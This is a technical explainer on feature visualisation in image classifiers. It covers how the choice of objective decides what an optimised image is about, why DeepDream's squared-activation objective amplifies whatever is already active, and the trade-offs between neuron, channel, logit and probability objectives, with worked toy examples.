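# Steerability in feature visualisation: choosing which part of a neural network, and which question, an optimised image is about

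## How an input is optimised to show what part of a network responds to

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. A researcher picks a part, and an optimisation procedure builds an input, usually an image, that makes the part respond strongly. If the image is full of stripes, a reasonable first guess is that the part detects stripes.

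Neuroscience has an older version of this. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, opens with this experiment. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another. An artificial network requires less guessing because its response is a differentiable function of the pixels, so researchers can calculate which way to change each pixel to strengthen the response.

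### The parts of an image classifier

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel) and outputs a score for each class it was trained on. Most of the networks discussed here were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos, usually with 1,000 classes such as "bell pepper" and "ostrich".

Each layer between the input and the scores computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the classic kind for images, a layer runs many feature detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents the result as a cube of numbers, with two dimensions for the position in the image, across and down, and the third for the detector.

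Each number in the cube is an activation. The unit that outputs it, one detector at one position, is a neuron. The same detector across all positions is a channel. A layer with 500 detectors and a grid of 14 by 14 positions therefore has 500 channels and 98,000 neurons. Researchers mostly look at channels because there are far fewer of them. According to *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, detectors in the first convolutional layers usually respond to edges and simple textures, those in later layers to more complex textures and patterns, and those in the last layers to objects or parts of objects.

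At the very end the network has one number per class, the logit, which is the raw score for that class. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σₖ exp(S(k))

where S(c) is the logit of class c. The difference between a logit and a probability looks like bookkeeping, but it matters a good deal once somebody tries to push one of them up.

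### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what each detector detects, until the scores for the training images come out right. Activation maximisation turns this round. The weights stay fixed and the image changes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the technique and gave it its name. The steps are these:

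1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose an objective, the single number to raise. The simplest is the activation of one neuron.
3. Choose a starting image, often random noise, sometimes a photo.
4. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the objective would rise if that value went up slightly.
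5. Change all the pixel values by a small step along the gradient.
6. Go back to step 4, and stop when the objective has passed some threshold, or hardly rises any more, or the budget of steps has run out.

Steps 4 and 5 replace the image x with x + ε · ∂s/∂x, where s is the objective and ε is the step size. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes the gradient by working back to the pixels.

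*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows one such run on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. The target is unit 11 of mixed4a, a middle layer, and the image develops from noise at step 0 to a finished picture at step 2,048. The paper's standard setting is 2,560 steps. The method has changed little since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. A transformer has no convolutional channels, so Zhu and Cangelosi use one hidden dimension, pooled over all the patches, as the equivalent.

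Left to itself, though, the procedure tends to produce rubbish. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier: the unit responds strongly, the network classifies the image as a bell pepper, and a person sees high-frequency noise. Researchers therefore add something that keeps the image within reach of human interpretation, and the problem takes its general form:

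x* = argmax over x of [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x* is the finished image, s(x) is the score of the target, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The user makes three choices, one of which doesn't appear in the formula.

The target score s determines which part of the network the image is optimised to activate. For a neuron, s is its activation. For a channel, s is the sum or average of the same detector's activations over all positions. Each neuron in an early layer covers only a small patch of the image, so the pattern repeats, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes its images for such a layer as tilings. For a class, s is usually the logit. Researchers can also choose a group of neurons for a particular purpose. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) first identifies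 the neurons that contributed to a prediction, then uses the sum of their activations as s to see what those neurons have in common.

R is the prior, any assumption or constraint that keeps the image close to natural ones. *SALVE* (2025) optimises images for features that a second network has learned from the activations of the first. It penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and it randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image before each step. These transformations are not a penalty in the formula, but they also act as a prior because they suppress patterns that activate the network only at one exact placement.

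The result also depends on the starting image, which the formula doesn't show. The function s has many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs a nearby one instead of finding the highest. When the search starts from a photo, the nearest peak may be very close to that photo. Nguyen and colleagues mention a known case in which tiny changes to a picture of a school bus make the network label it "ostrich", although it still looks like a bus. Such a run raises its objective but shows little about what an ostrich looks like to the network.

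### Steerability

Steerability is how far a researcher can choose, before optimisation starts, which target the optimised input is about and which question about that target it addresses. The term is descriptive and has no unit or benchmark, but it can be used to compare optimisation objectives.

Most of the steerability comes from the choice of the objective, s. If s is the activation of a single channel, the researcher knows from the outset which channel the image is being optimised for. If s combines the activations of a whole layer, as the DeepDream objective does by summing their squares, she knows only the layer. She can also ask different questions about the same target, such as what increases a channel's activation, what decreases it, or how a given photo would have to differ for the channel to respond to it.

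Even when a researcher chooses s exactly, not every detail of the picture is evidence about the target, because R and the starting image also affect the pixels.

Steerability in this sense can be confused with activation steering, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as modifying a model's activations during a forward pass to influence what it does downstream. Feature visualisation changes the model's input instead. The two methods can give very different results for the same feature. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) tried both on a feature inside a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The optimised image had clear diagonal strokes, but steering with the feature produced generic-looking images with no consistent diagonal structure. The paper's explanation is that steering reveals a feature's downstream effects, while optimisation reveals what activates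 it.

### Why not look through the dataset?

A much simpler way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of real images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Researchers call these images dataset examples. Because this method is simpler, it is reasonable to ask why researchers would use gradients to optimise an image instead.

Photographs often show several things together, so it can be hard to tell which one a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. It could be responding to either the bird or the branch. Molnar's example is a dog with a tennis ball. More photos help only if the collection contains the bird without the branch, and it may not. Erhan and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2009. Somebody has to decide how many top images to keep and how to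 work out what they share. Perhaps only part of each image matters, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

Optimisation from noise tests this more directly, because it changes pixels only in so far as doing so raises the objective. If the neuron responds to the bird alone, the gradient gives no reason to add a branch, so if the image comes out with both, the branch probably contributed to the response. This is the sense in which *Feature Visualization* claims that optimisation separates the causes of a behaviour from what merely correlates with them. The paper sets dataset examples beside optimised images for four units of the layer mixed4a. The photos for unit 6 suggest baseballs, while the optimised image suggests stripes, presumably the stitching. For unit 240 the choice is between animal faces and snouts, for unit 453 between clouds and fluffiness in general, and for unit 492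 between buildings and the sky around them.

These are four examples, and the article doesn't report how often the two methods disagree. The argument also weakens as the prior gets stronger, because a prior learned from real photos can put the branch back into the image.

A second advantage of optimisation is that it isn't limited to existing images. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes this point about concepts that researchers represent as directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's channels treated as one vector. The top dataset examples for a direction can only come from the available samples, although in that paper they mostly agreed with the optimised images. Optimisation also lets researchers ask questions that no fixed collection of images could answer, such as how a particular image would have to change for one more neuron to respond.

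Dataset examples are real and varied, and they cover the whole range of activations, from images that do not activate a neuron to images that activate it strongly. Optimisation generally gives one extreme case, which can mislead even when it is genuine. For unit 143 of mixed4a, the plain optimised image has eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images that had to differ from each other. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detects fur. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. No single optimised image would have revealed the spoon, so it is sensible to form a guess from optimised images and test it on real ones.

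### Choosing the target before DeepDream

Google researchers published DeepDream in 2015. By then people had been optimising images for targets of their own choosing for six years.

Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained without labels on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. They chose one hidden unit, started from random pixels and followed the gradient to increase the unit's response. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm (roughly, the overall contrast) of the training data. Without a limit on the norm, a stronger image would always score higher, at least in the first layer, where a unit responds in proportion to its input. With the limit, the best input for a first-layer unit is a copy of its own weights, so the method can be checked against them.

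Nobody knew what patterns to expect for deeper units. The researchers ran the optimisation from nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern, since such functions are generally bumpy. They then fed each unit's pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly all the other units responded. The match between each pattern and its own unit stood out clearly, and they concluded that the patterns were mostly specific to one unit. This was an early sign that an image can be optimised for a chosen unit, though the images were very small. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same pattern, and the researchers doubted that one simple picture could describe what a higher unit responds to in large images.

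Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the classes of a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photos. Because the network was trained with labels, they already knew which output unit stood for which class. Earlier work on an unlabelled network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the right unit. They started from an image of zeros, maximised the class score minus λ times the sum of squared pixel values, and added the average training image to the result. The pictures showed recognisable features of the chosen class, often several aspects of it at once.

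Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability. If there are only two classes and both have a logit of 5, each has a probability of one half. Lowering the second logit to 0 raises the probability of the first class to about 0.99, although its own logit hasn't changed. An optimiser that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes, and the image needn't contain any more of the class that the researcher asked about. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability and found the results less distinct, which they took as confirmation. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits, but they were less sure of the reason and suggested that it may be harder to optimise through the softmax.

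## What DeepDream optimises, and which questions it cannot answer

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google research blog post that led to DeepDream, describes two procedures, the second of which is DeepDream. The first is close to what Simonyan and colleagues had done two years earlier. It starts from random noise and optimises an image for the class "banana", with a prior that keeps the image's statistics close to those of photos, for instance by making neighbouring pixels correlate.

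The purpose was to check what the network had learned. A network that has learned forks properly should recognise one by its handle and two to four tines, and should ignore size, colour and orientation. The images optimised for dumbbells did contain dumbbells, but with a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. The authors suggested that the training photos might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

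This evidence is thin, because the post shows four dumbbell images and doesn't report how the classifier responds to a dumbbell on its own. Still, the images are evidence about what raises the classifier's response for "dumbbell". The researchers optimised for that class, so the procedure would favour arms only if arms, or something that comes with them, raised the response. This could be tested by photographing a dumbbell without an arm and checking whether the score drops.

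The post then moves from prescribing which feature to amplify to letting "the network make that decision". The procedure takes a photo and a chosen layer, and amplifies whatever that layer detects in the photo. The post summarises this as: "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud looks a little like a bird, the procedure makes it look more like one, the network responds more strongly to the bird, and after enough rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky. The network was trained mostly on images of animals, so the clouds filled up with creatures that the post labels "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird". Two weeks later, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) released the code so that anyone could do the same to their own photos.

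The network's "decision" is just arithmetic in the objective, and it is short enough to follow in full.

### How the objective weights the features

The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, gives the aim as maximising the L2 norm of a layer's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The code does this in one line: it copies the layer's activations into the place where the gradient belongs. That is exactly the gradient of

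J(x) = ½ Σᵢ aᵢ(x)²

because the derivative of ½a² is a. (The L2 norm has a gradient in the same direction, and the code rescales every step to a standard size anyway, so the two versions produce the same image.) Carried back to the pixels, the gradient is

∂J/∂x = Σᵢ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x

Here ∂aᵢ/∂x is the change to the image that would raise feature i fastest. The sum adds these changes for every feature in the layer, each multiplied by that feature's current activation. A feature at 6 therefore gets twice the weight of a feature at 3, and a feature at 0 gets none. Features that went up in one step get more weight in the next, and this feedback loop turns the cloud into a bird.

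DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in a layer. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as activation maximisation for all the layer's units simultaneously. The sum does include every unit, but because the activations are squared, inactive units contribute nothing to the gradient.

By default, the DeepDream notebook uses a middle layer of GoogLeNet and takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, each 1.4 times the one before. Before every step, it shifts the image at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction. The notebook presents the multiple sizes and random shifts as tricks for getting good images, and neither changes the objective.

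### A layer with three features

Suppose a layer has three features, each a weighted sum of the pixels, aᵢ = wᵢ · x. The three weight vectors are at right angles to one another, so changing the image along one of them changes only that feature's activation. The vectors have squared lengths 1, 2 and 1. The starting photo gives the activations (3, 1, 0), and the step size is 0.1.

One DeepDream step adds 0.1 · (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃) to the image. Because the vectors are at right angles, the activation of feature i goes from aᵢ to

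aᵢ + 0.1 · aᵢ · |wᵢ|² = aᵢ · (1 + 0.1 · |wᵢ|²)

The first activation grows by a factor of 1.1 a step and the second by a factor of 1.2. The third also has a factor of 1.1, but it starts at zero and so stays at zero. If the researcher instead maximises a₃ alone, each step adds 0.1 · w₃ to the image. The third activation then rises by 0.1 a step, and the other two stay at 3 and 1.

| Step | First feature, DeepDream | Second feature, DeepDream | Third feature, DeepDream | Third feature, objective a₃ |
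|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 7.78 | 6.19 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 9.42 | 8.92 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 13 | 10.36 | 10.70 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 20.18 | 38.34 | 0 | 2.0 |

The second feature overtakes the first at step 13. Stopping at step 10 gives an image in which the first feature is strongest, while stopping at step 20 gives one in which the second is almost twice as strong as the first. No number of steps produces an image of the third. Even if the photo had activated the third feature slightly, at 0.01, it would have stayed at one three-hundredth of the first, because both features grow at the same rate.

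With the objective a₃, the finished image still contains the photo, and the first feature is still stronger than the third. But the researcher knows that the change is about the third feature, because subtracting the photo leaves only a multiple of w₃.

In real networks, the features' weight vectors overlap, so increasing one feature also changes others, and a feature at 0 may rise because it resembles an active one. Most layers also pass their values through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit that the ReLU has set to zero usually has a zero gradient too, so gradient ascent cannot increase it even when the objective is that unit alone. The usual fix is to optimise the value before the ReLU.

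Still, the toy layer explains why the original photo eventually becomes irrelevant. In the long run the feature with the largest growth factor dominates, provided that the photo activated it at all. (If features overlap, a mixture of them dominates, and the process is called power iteration.) Users of the notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, could see this for themselves by running a loop that zooms into the finished image a little, feeds it back in, and repeats this a hundred times. Some patterns turn up more often than others, which the notebook calls "suggestive of basins of attraction". A real network isn't linear, so it can have many such patterns, while the toy layer has one.

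The growth factor depends on |wᵢ|², the feature's gain, which is partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLUs, halving all the weights of one channel, including its constant term, and doubling the weights the next layer applies to that channel leaves the network's outputs unchanged for every image. In the toy layer, halving w₂ lowers its squared length from 2 to 0.5 and its starting activation from 1 to 0.5. The second feature then grows by a factor of 1.05 a step and never catches up with the first, so the dream changes even though the classifier doesn't. An objective on the second feature alone doesn't have this problem, since halving w₂ shortens the steps without changing their direction.

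### From the image to a claim about one feature

Now suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a certain channel detects dogs' snouts. She runs DeepDream on the channel's layer, and the image fills with snouts. It is tempting to take this as a yes. The argument against doing so goes like this:

1. An image supports a claim about what one component responds to only if that component shaped the image.
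2. Every active feature in the layer, the starting image and the features' relative gains all shape a DeepDream image.
3. So a DeepDream image can't support a claim about one component.

Premise 1 is too strict. Dataset examples are evidence about a neuron, even though researchers only selected them and no neuron shaped them, so the premise should say "shaped or selected". Premise 2 also needs a small addition, because the component in question may be one of the many that shaped the image, and the researcher has no way to tell its share from the rest.

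She could try to recover that share by running the finished dream back through the network and measuring how strongly her channel responds. This would tell her something about the channel, but it uses the dream as one more test image, and a poor one. The problem of the bird on the branch is worse here because a dream shows what many features respond to, all amplified together. A strong response therefore has more possible causes than it would with a photo of a dog.

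Starting from random noise removes the photo's influence. Mordvintsev and colleagues point out that the result then comes purely from the network, and their images from noise are full of structure. In the toy layer, noise might start all three features at 1. After 13 steps they stand at 3.45, 10.70 and 3.45, and the gap keeps widening. The gains still influence the result, and the researcher has no more control over which feature dominates than she had before.

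Maximising the plain sum of the activations, without squaring them, helps a little. The toy features then rise by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 a step whatever their present values, so the third is now amplified too. But all three change the same image, so the researcher again has to guess which part of the change belongs to which feature.

Premise 2 is a claim about the objective, so changing only the objective should change the image. Mordvintsev's later notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, in a copy that izgzhen posted in 2018, comes close to testing this by applying the same routine to the same landscape photo with two objectives. When the objective is the squared activations of a whole layer, the photo fills with dogs and animal-like shapes, which the notebook attributes to the nature of the ImageNet photos. When the objective is channel 139 of a neighbouring layer, the notebook describes a "flower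 dream". The comparison isn't perfectly clean because the layer changes too, but the photo, number of steps and step size stay the same, and somebody had picked the channel that produces the flowers.

Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024), in *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, made the swap systematically, for a quite different purpose. They wanted to imitate the hallucinations that people have with Parkinson's disease, with loss of sight and on psychedelic drugs, and they needed a setting for how far a hallucination depends on what is in front of the person. They used three rules for what to amplify:

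- Under the "Fixed" rule they chose one neuron in advance, and the procedure optimised the image for it whatever the photo showed.
- Under the "Deep-Dream" rule the procedure pushed all the neurons that the photo activated, in proportion to their activation, and the result could mix several categories.
- Under the "Winner-Take-All" rule it pushed only the neuron that the photo activated most.

The last rule helps show what steerability adds. It has a single target, so its image is about one neuron, which a researcher can identify afterwards. In the toy layer, it would pick the first feature and raise it by 0.1 a step. But she can't use it to study the third feature, or any other neuron she chose beforehand, unless she happens to have a photo that activates that neuron more than all the others.

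The conclusion in line 3 applies only to claims about a particular component. If snouts grow out of random noise, something in the network responds to snout-like shapes. The image doesn't show which unit it is, whether there is one or forty, or whether the unit of interest is among them. If no snouts appear, that shows very little, because a snout detector whose activation starts at zero stays at zero. It would therefore be unwise to rely on DeepDream to check a network for an unwanted feature. If DeepDream adds arms next to the dumbbells in a photo of a gym, the layer may link arms with dumbbells, or it may have an arm detector that responded to an arm already in the photo.

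All this concerns the objective. People use the name DeepDream loosely, and work that carries it can have a well-defined target. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) has a section on "empirical deep dream" that describes optimising an image for one chosen direction in a layer, such as the one for knitted texture. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) defines DeepDream by the L2 norm of a layer, then replaces the norm with a chosen direction under the same heading. In *DeepDream at the Neuron Level*, Fu (2023) uses the name for raising the response of one channel. Fu calls this an artistic tool rather than a scientific one, but for a different reason, which is that it amplifies the pattern that the channel responds to most strongly at every position in the image at once, and no natural image would have that.

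### What a user of DeepDream can still choose

DeepDream leaves its user several choices. In the post that released the code, Mordvintsev and colleagues list the image, the layers, the number of iterations and how far to zoom in, and add that other trained networks will work too. The choice of photo strongly affects what appears. In *Inceptionism*, horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear in pictures of leaves, so a user who wants pagodas can start with a photo that has a horizon.

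Steering DeepDream by choosing the photo is close to circular for a researcher with a question about a particular channel. She needs a photo in which that channel is already among the most active features, and she would find one by looking through the channel's dataset examples. Those examples are already relevant to her question, and DeepDream only exaggerates them.

The released code also came to include a version with more control. *Guided Deep Dreams* (2015), a hobbyist's blog post from the end of July, reports that Google had recently added it to the example. The user supplies a second image, the guide. The notebook records the guide's activations at a chosen layer, which gives one list of numbers, with one number per channel, for every position in the guide. For each position in the image under construction, it then finds the position in the guide whose list matches best, measured by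 the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up). The objective is the sum of these best matches:

J(x) = Σₚ max over q of ( aₚ · g_q )

where aₚ is the list of activations at position p of the image and g_q is the list at position q of the guide. The push at position p is simply the matching list from the guide, so it no longer depends on how active each feature is now.

Using a guide makes DeepDream more steerable, but the starting photo still influences which part of the guide gets used. In the toy layer, the image starts with activations (3, 1, 0). If the guide has a single position, with activations (0, 1, 2), one step raises both the second and third features. Plain DeepDream could never raise the third feature from zero, but here it rises together with the second because the guide contains both. If the guide also has a position with activations (2, 0, 0), that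 position is selected instead, because its dot product with the image is 6, against 1 for the first position. Only the first feature then rises, and the third stays at zero, as it did under plain DeepDream.

A guide that activated the third feature and nothing else would give the researcher exactly the objective she wants. Photos like that are hard to find, but she doesn't need one because she can write the objective down directly. The notebook suggests a way to do this, which is to select a subset of the activations to maximise. It used the guide only to make the pictures more varied and to change their style without a new set of training images. The hobbyist found that the higher layers were still biased towards dogs, though a carefully chosen guide could suppress this.

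Some questions, however, are about a whole layer. *Feature Visualization* recommends the DeepDream objective for these, and objectives on neurons or channels for individual features. One such question is how abstract a layer's features are. *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues, 2017) applied DeepDream to the same scene at three depths of one network. An early layer produced geometric patterns, a middle layer parts of objects, and a later layer features of whole categories. This comparison did not require choosing a channel, and visualising channels one by one would have taken much longer.

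Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed only that DeepDream gives a "qualitative sense" of a layer's level of abstraction, which seems right. Even for that purpose, the image shows the layer's most strongly amplified features, not a fair sample of all its features. A layer with a hundred texture detectors and one snout detector could look like a layer of snouts if the snout detector had the highest gain and something in the original photo activated it.

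For some purposes, people don't want to choose what the image is about. Suzuki (2026), in *Beyond the reducing valve*, values DeepDream as a model of hallucinations because its patterns are unpredictable and come from a network trained to recognise objects, with no person designing them. An artist might value DeepDream for similar reasons.

In March 2018, Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan looked back on the 2015 post, which Olah had co-written, in the Google post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They wrote that the same techniques could by then show "what individual neurons in a network do", whereas DeepDream had shown only what is "interesting to the network". They had found detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings in the middle of the network. A DeepDream image is likely to leave out what a button detector responds to, because the detector's activation and its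 weight in the gradient are both at or near zero unless the photo already contains something like a button.

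## Which part of the network to target: neurons, channels, classes and directions

A researcher who wants to see what that button detector responds to needs an objective that contains only the detector. *Feature Visualization* writes such objectives in array notation. The activation of channel z at position (x, y) of layer n is layerₙ[x, y, z]. A colon in place of an index means every value of that index, so layerₙ[:, :, z] is the whole channel. DeepDream's objective is the sum of the squares of all the activations in layerₙ[:, :, :], so the researcher can choose only the layer.

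| Target | Objective s | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layerₙ[x, y, z] | One copy of a pattern, in one part of the image |
| Channel | Sum or average of layerₙ[:, :, z] | The same pattern repeated across the image |
| Class, by logit | S(k) | Whatever raises the score of class k |
| Class, by probability | exp(S(k)) / Σⱼ exp(S(j)) | Whatever raises the score of class k or lowers the others |
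| Direction v | Σ_z v_z · layerₙ[x, y, z], at one position or averaged over all | Whatever the weighted combination of channels responds to |

### One copy of a pattern or many

A neuron in a convolutional network depends on only one patch of the image, its receptive field. The gradient is zero outside that patch, so optimising from a blank image leaves the rest blank. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, optimised images to activate either a single neuron or a whole channel in ResNet34, an image classifier. The single neuron was the one at the centre of the channel, and the channel objective was the average over all positions. In the deepest of the three layers they illustrate, the neuron's receptive field was 59 by 59 pixels, about 7% of a 224 by 224 image.

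A channel image repeats the pattern because a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere. If a pattern activates channel z in one place, it also activates z when moved elsewhere in the image. The channel's gradient is the sum of its neurons' gradients, and each neuron's gradient favours a copy of the pattern at that neuron's position. *Native Objectives*, a documentation page for the feature visualisation library Lucent, gives the same explanation. Lucent optimises the channel average by default, and its neuron objective uses the centre position unless the user picks another.

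A row of five pixels illustrates this. Suppose a detector outputs twice the value of a pixel minus the values of its two neighbours, so that it responds to a bright dot between dark ones. The neuron centred on the second pixel has the gradient (−1, 2, −1, 0, 0), and following it draws one dot. If the starting image activates the detector at both the second and fourth pixels, the gradients of those two neurons add up to (−1, 2, −2, 2, −1), which gives two dots with a dark gap between them. In a longer row, the result would be stripes.

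A viewer can mistake the repetition for part of what the channel detects. For example, a channel that detects single dots and one that detects rows of dots could have similar channel images, and the neuron images would help to tell them apart. Kobayashi and Shouno found that their neuron images resembled the average of the photo patches that activated the neuron. Their channel images looked better but varied with the experimental conditions.

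Olah and colleagues nevertheless used the channel objective for most of their images. It loses little for texture detectors, because a texture repeats anyway. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* suggests that the neuron objective often helps from layer mixed4c onwards, where the patterns include houses and dogs on leashes, presumably because the channel objective would have to fit several copies of a whole dog into the same space.

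### Reading the activation before the ReLU

A ReLU often sets a neuron to zero, which leaves the optimiser with no gradient. A curve-detecting channel in GoogLeNet, unit 379 of layer 3b, has an average value of about −200 before the ReLU. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that it rises above zero in only 11% of cases across the dataset. If random noise affected the network as photos do, a run aimed at one of this channel's neurons would start with no gradient about nine times in ten. The value before the ReLU still changes with the pixels, so the optimiser can raise it from −200 to above zero.

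The negative values are also informative. Cammarata and colleagues sorted photos by the channel's value before the ReLU. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, while the most negative came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the channel's preferred orientation. The ReLU would set all of these values to zero.

Reading activations before the ReLU causes a problem when the objective is a whole channel. In the row of pixels above, suppose that every position counts, whether or not the detector is active there. A pixel in the middle of a long row gets +2 from the neuron centred on it and −1 from each neighbouring neuron, for a total of zero. Only pixels at the two ends of the row then affect the objective. The cancellation is less exact in deeper layers, because earlier ReLUs make the response non-linear, but the gradients from inactive positions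 can still oppose those from active ones. A neuron objective avoids this because it counts only one position.

### Logits against probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because a class can become more probable without any new evidence for it. In a network with three classes and logits (2, 2, 0), the first class has a probability of 0.47, and lowering only the second logit to −1 raises that probability to 0.84.

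The derivatives of the softmax give the reward for each kind of change:

∂P(c)/∂S(c) = P(c) · (1 − P(c))

∂P(c)/∂S(k) = −P(c) · P(k), for every other class k

With logits of (2, 2, 0), raising the first logit by a small amount increases the first class's probability by 0.25 times that amount. Lowering the second logit by the same amount increases it by 0.22 times that amount, and lowering the third by 0.03 times. The effects of lowering each of the other logits always add up to the effect of raising the chosen one, because the probabilities of the other classes sum to 1 − P(c). The problem is therefore worst when one similar class has most of the remaining probability. An image optimised for the probability of one dog breed may get much of its appearance from suppressing another breed.

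Olah and colleagues suggested instead that logits may give better images because the softmax is harder to optimise through. This could be because its derivatives are sometimes very small. If a classifier with 1,000 classes gives every class a probability of about 0.001 on a noise image, the factor P(c) in the formulas shrinks every derivative to a thousandth or less. The derivatives also approach zero as P(c) approaches 1.

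Optimising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor P(c), so the derivative is 1 − P(c) for the chosen class and −P(k) for any other class. Olah and colleagues tried a version of this, called the LogSumExp trick, and it didn't seem better than raw probabilities. This counts somewhat against their rival explanation, since the logarithm removes the small gradients at the start but keeps the reward for suppressing other classes. However, they report only their experience, without measurements, and the images could be worse for both reasons. They add that a strong prior learned from real images fixes the problem, and that the probability can then be a principled objective.

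Neither the logit nor the probability is always the right objective. Maximising the probability targets what distinguishes a class from the others, which is sometimes what a researcher wants to know. A logit is also not a pure measure of evidence for its class. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training on the usual classification loss determines only the differences between logits.

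This matters most when there are only two classes. Webb, Lei and colleagues (*Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, 2018) trained a classifier to tell two types of white blood cell apart, with 95% accuracy. Images optimised for channels in the early layers showed colours, edges and textures. Beyond the sixth of ten convolutional layers, the images became hard to interpret, and a few similar patterns dominated. Webb and colleagues suggest that the late layers represent the difference between the two cell types, and that this difference may not look like anything to a person. They compare it to asking what the difference between a cat and a dog looks like.

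### The GoogLeNet catalogue and the curve detectors

Since any channel can be the objective, a researcher can visualise every channel in turn. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (2017) does this for GoogLeNet, from layer 3a to layer 5b. The images for layers 3a and 3b show local textures. They become much more complex at 4a, where bookshelves and the first parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes, appear. Layer 4b has a detector for billiard balls and one for trees with sky above and ground below. The images for layer 4c, where the appendix recommends starting, show palm trees and many kinds of wheel.

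Unlike a DeepDream image, the catalogue gives each channel its own picture and address, so other people can look up the same channel and test claims about it.

Cammarata and colleagues did that in 2020 for ten channels of layer 3b in the same network. They call the network InceptionV1 and its channels neurons. They wanted to persuade sceptics that at least some units detect something people can describe, and they chose curves because curves are easy to draw and the layer is only a few steps from the pixels. They separated four claims: that curves cause the response rather than merely accompany its cause, that the units respond to many kinds of curves, that they respond to nothing else of importance, and that together they cover all orientations.

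Cammarata and colleagues started with optimised images. Every run produced curves, even when the objective rewarded differences between the images. The images also showed details nobody had asked about, such as a weak preference for small lines perpendicular to the curve. But a unit that responds strongly to curves could also respond weakly to something else, and images of its strongest response would not reveal that. They write that there is "no substitute" for looking at responses to real images.

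Many of the photos that activated unit 379 most strongly were of clocks. To find out whether the unit detected curves or clocks, they used three further tests:

- Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as containing a matching curve, an imperfect one, an opposing one or none. The labels separated well by activation, and the strongest responses went with matching curves.
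- The researchers rotated natural images and recorded all ten units. Each responded most at its own orientation, and as one fell silent another took over.
- They drew artificial curves. A plain drawing could push a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to the dataset, so the unit doesn't need a clock.

The claim that the units respond to nothing else is the hardest to establish. Unit 379 is inactive or barely active most of the time. Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by how much it contributes to the unit's average output. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for only 55%. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a visualisation of what had driven the unit did reveal faint curves that the labeller had missed. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature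 sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations.

### Units that respond to several things

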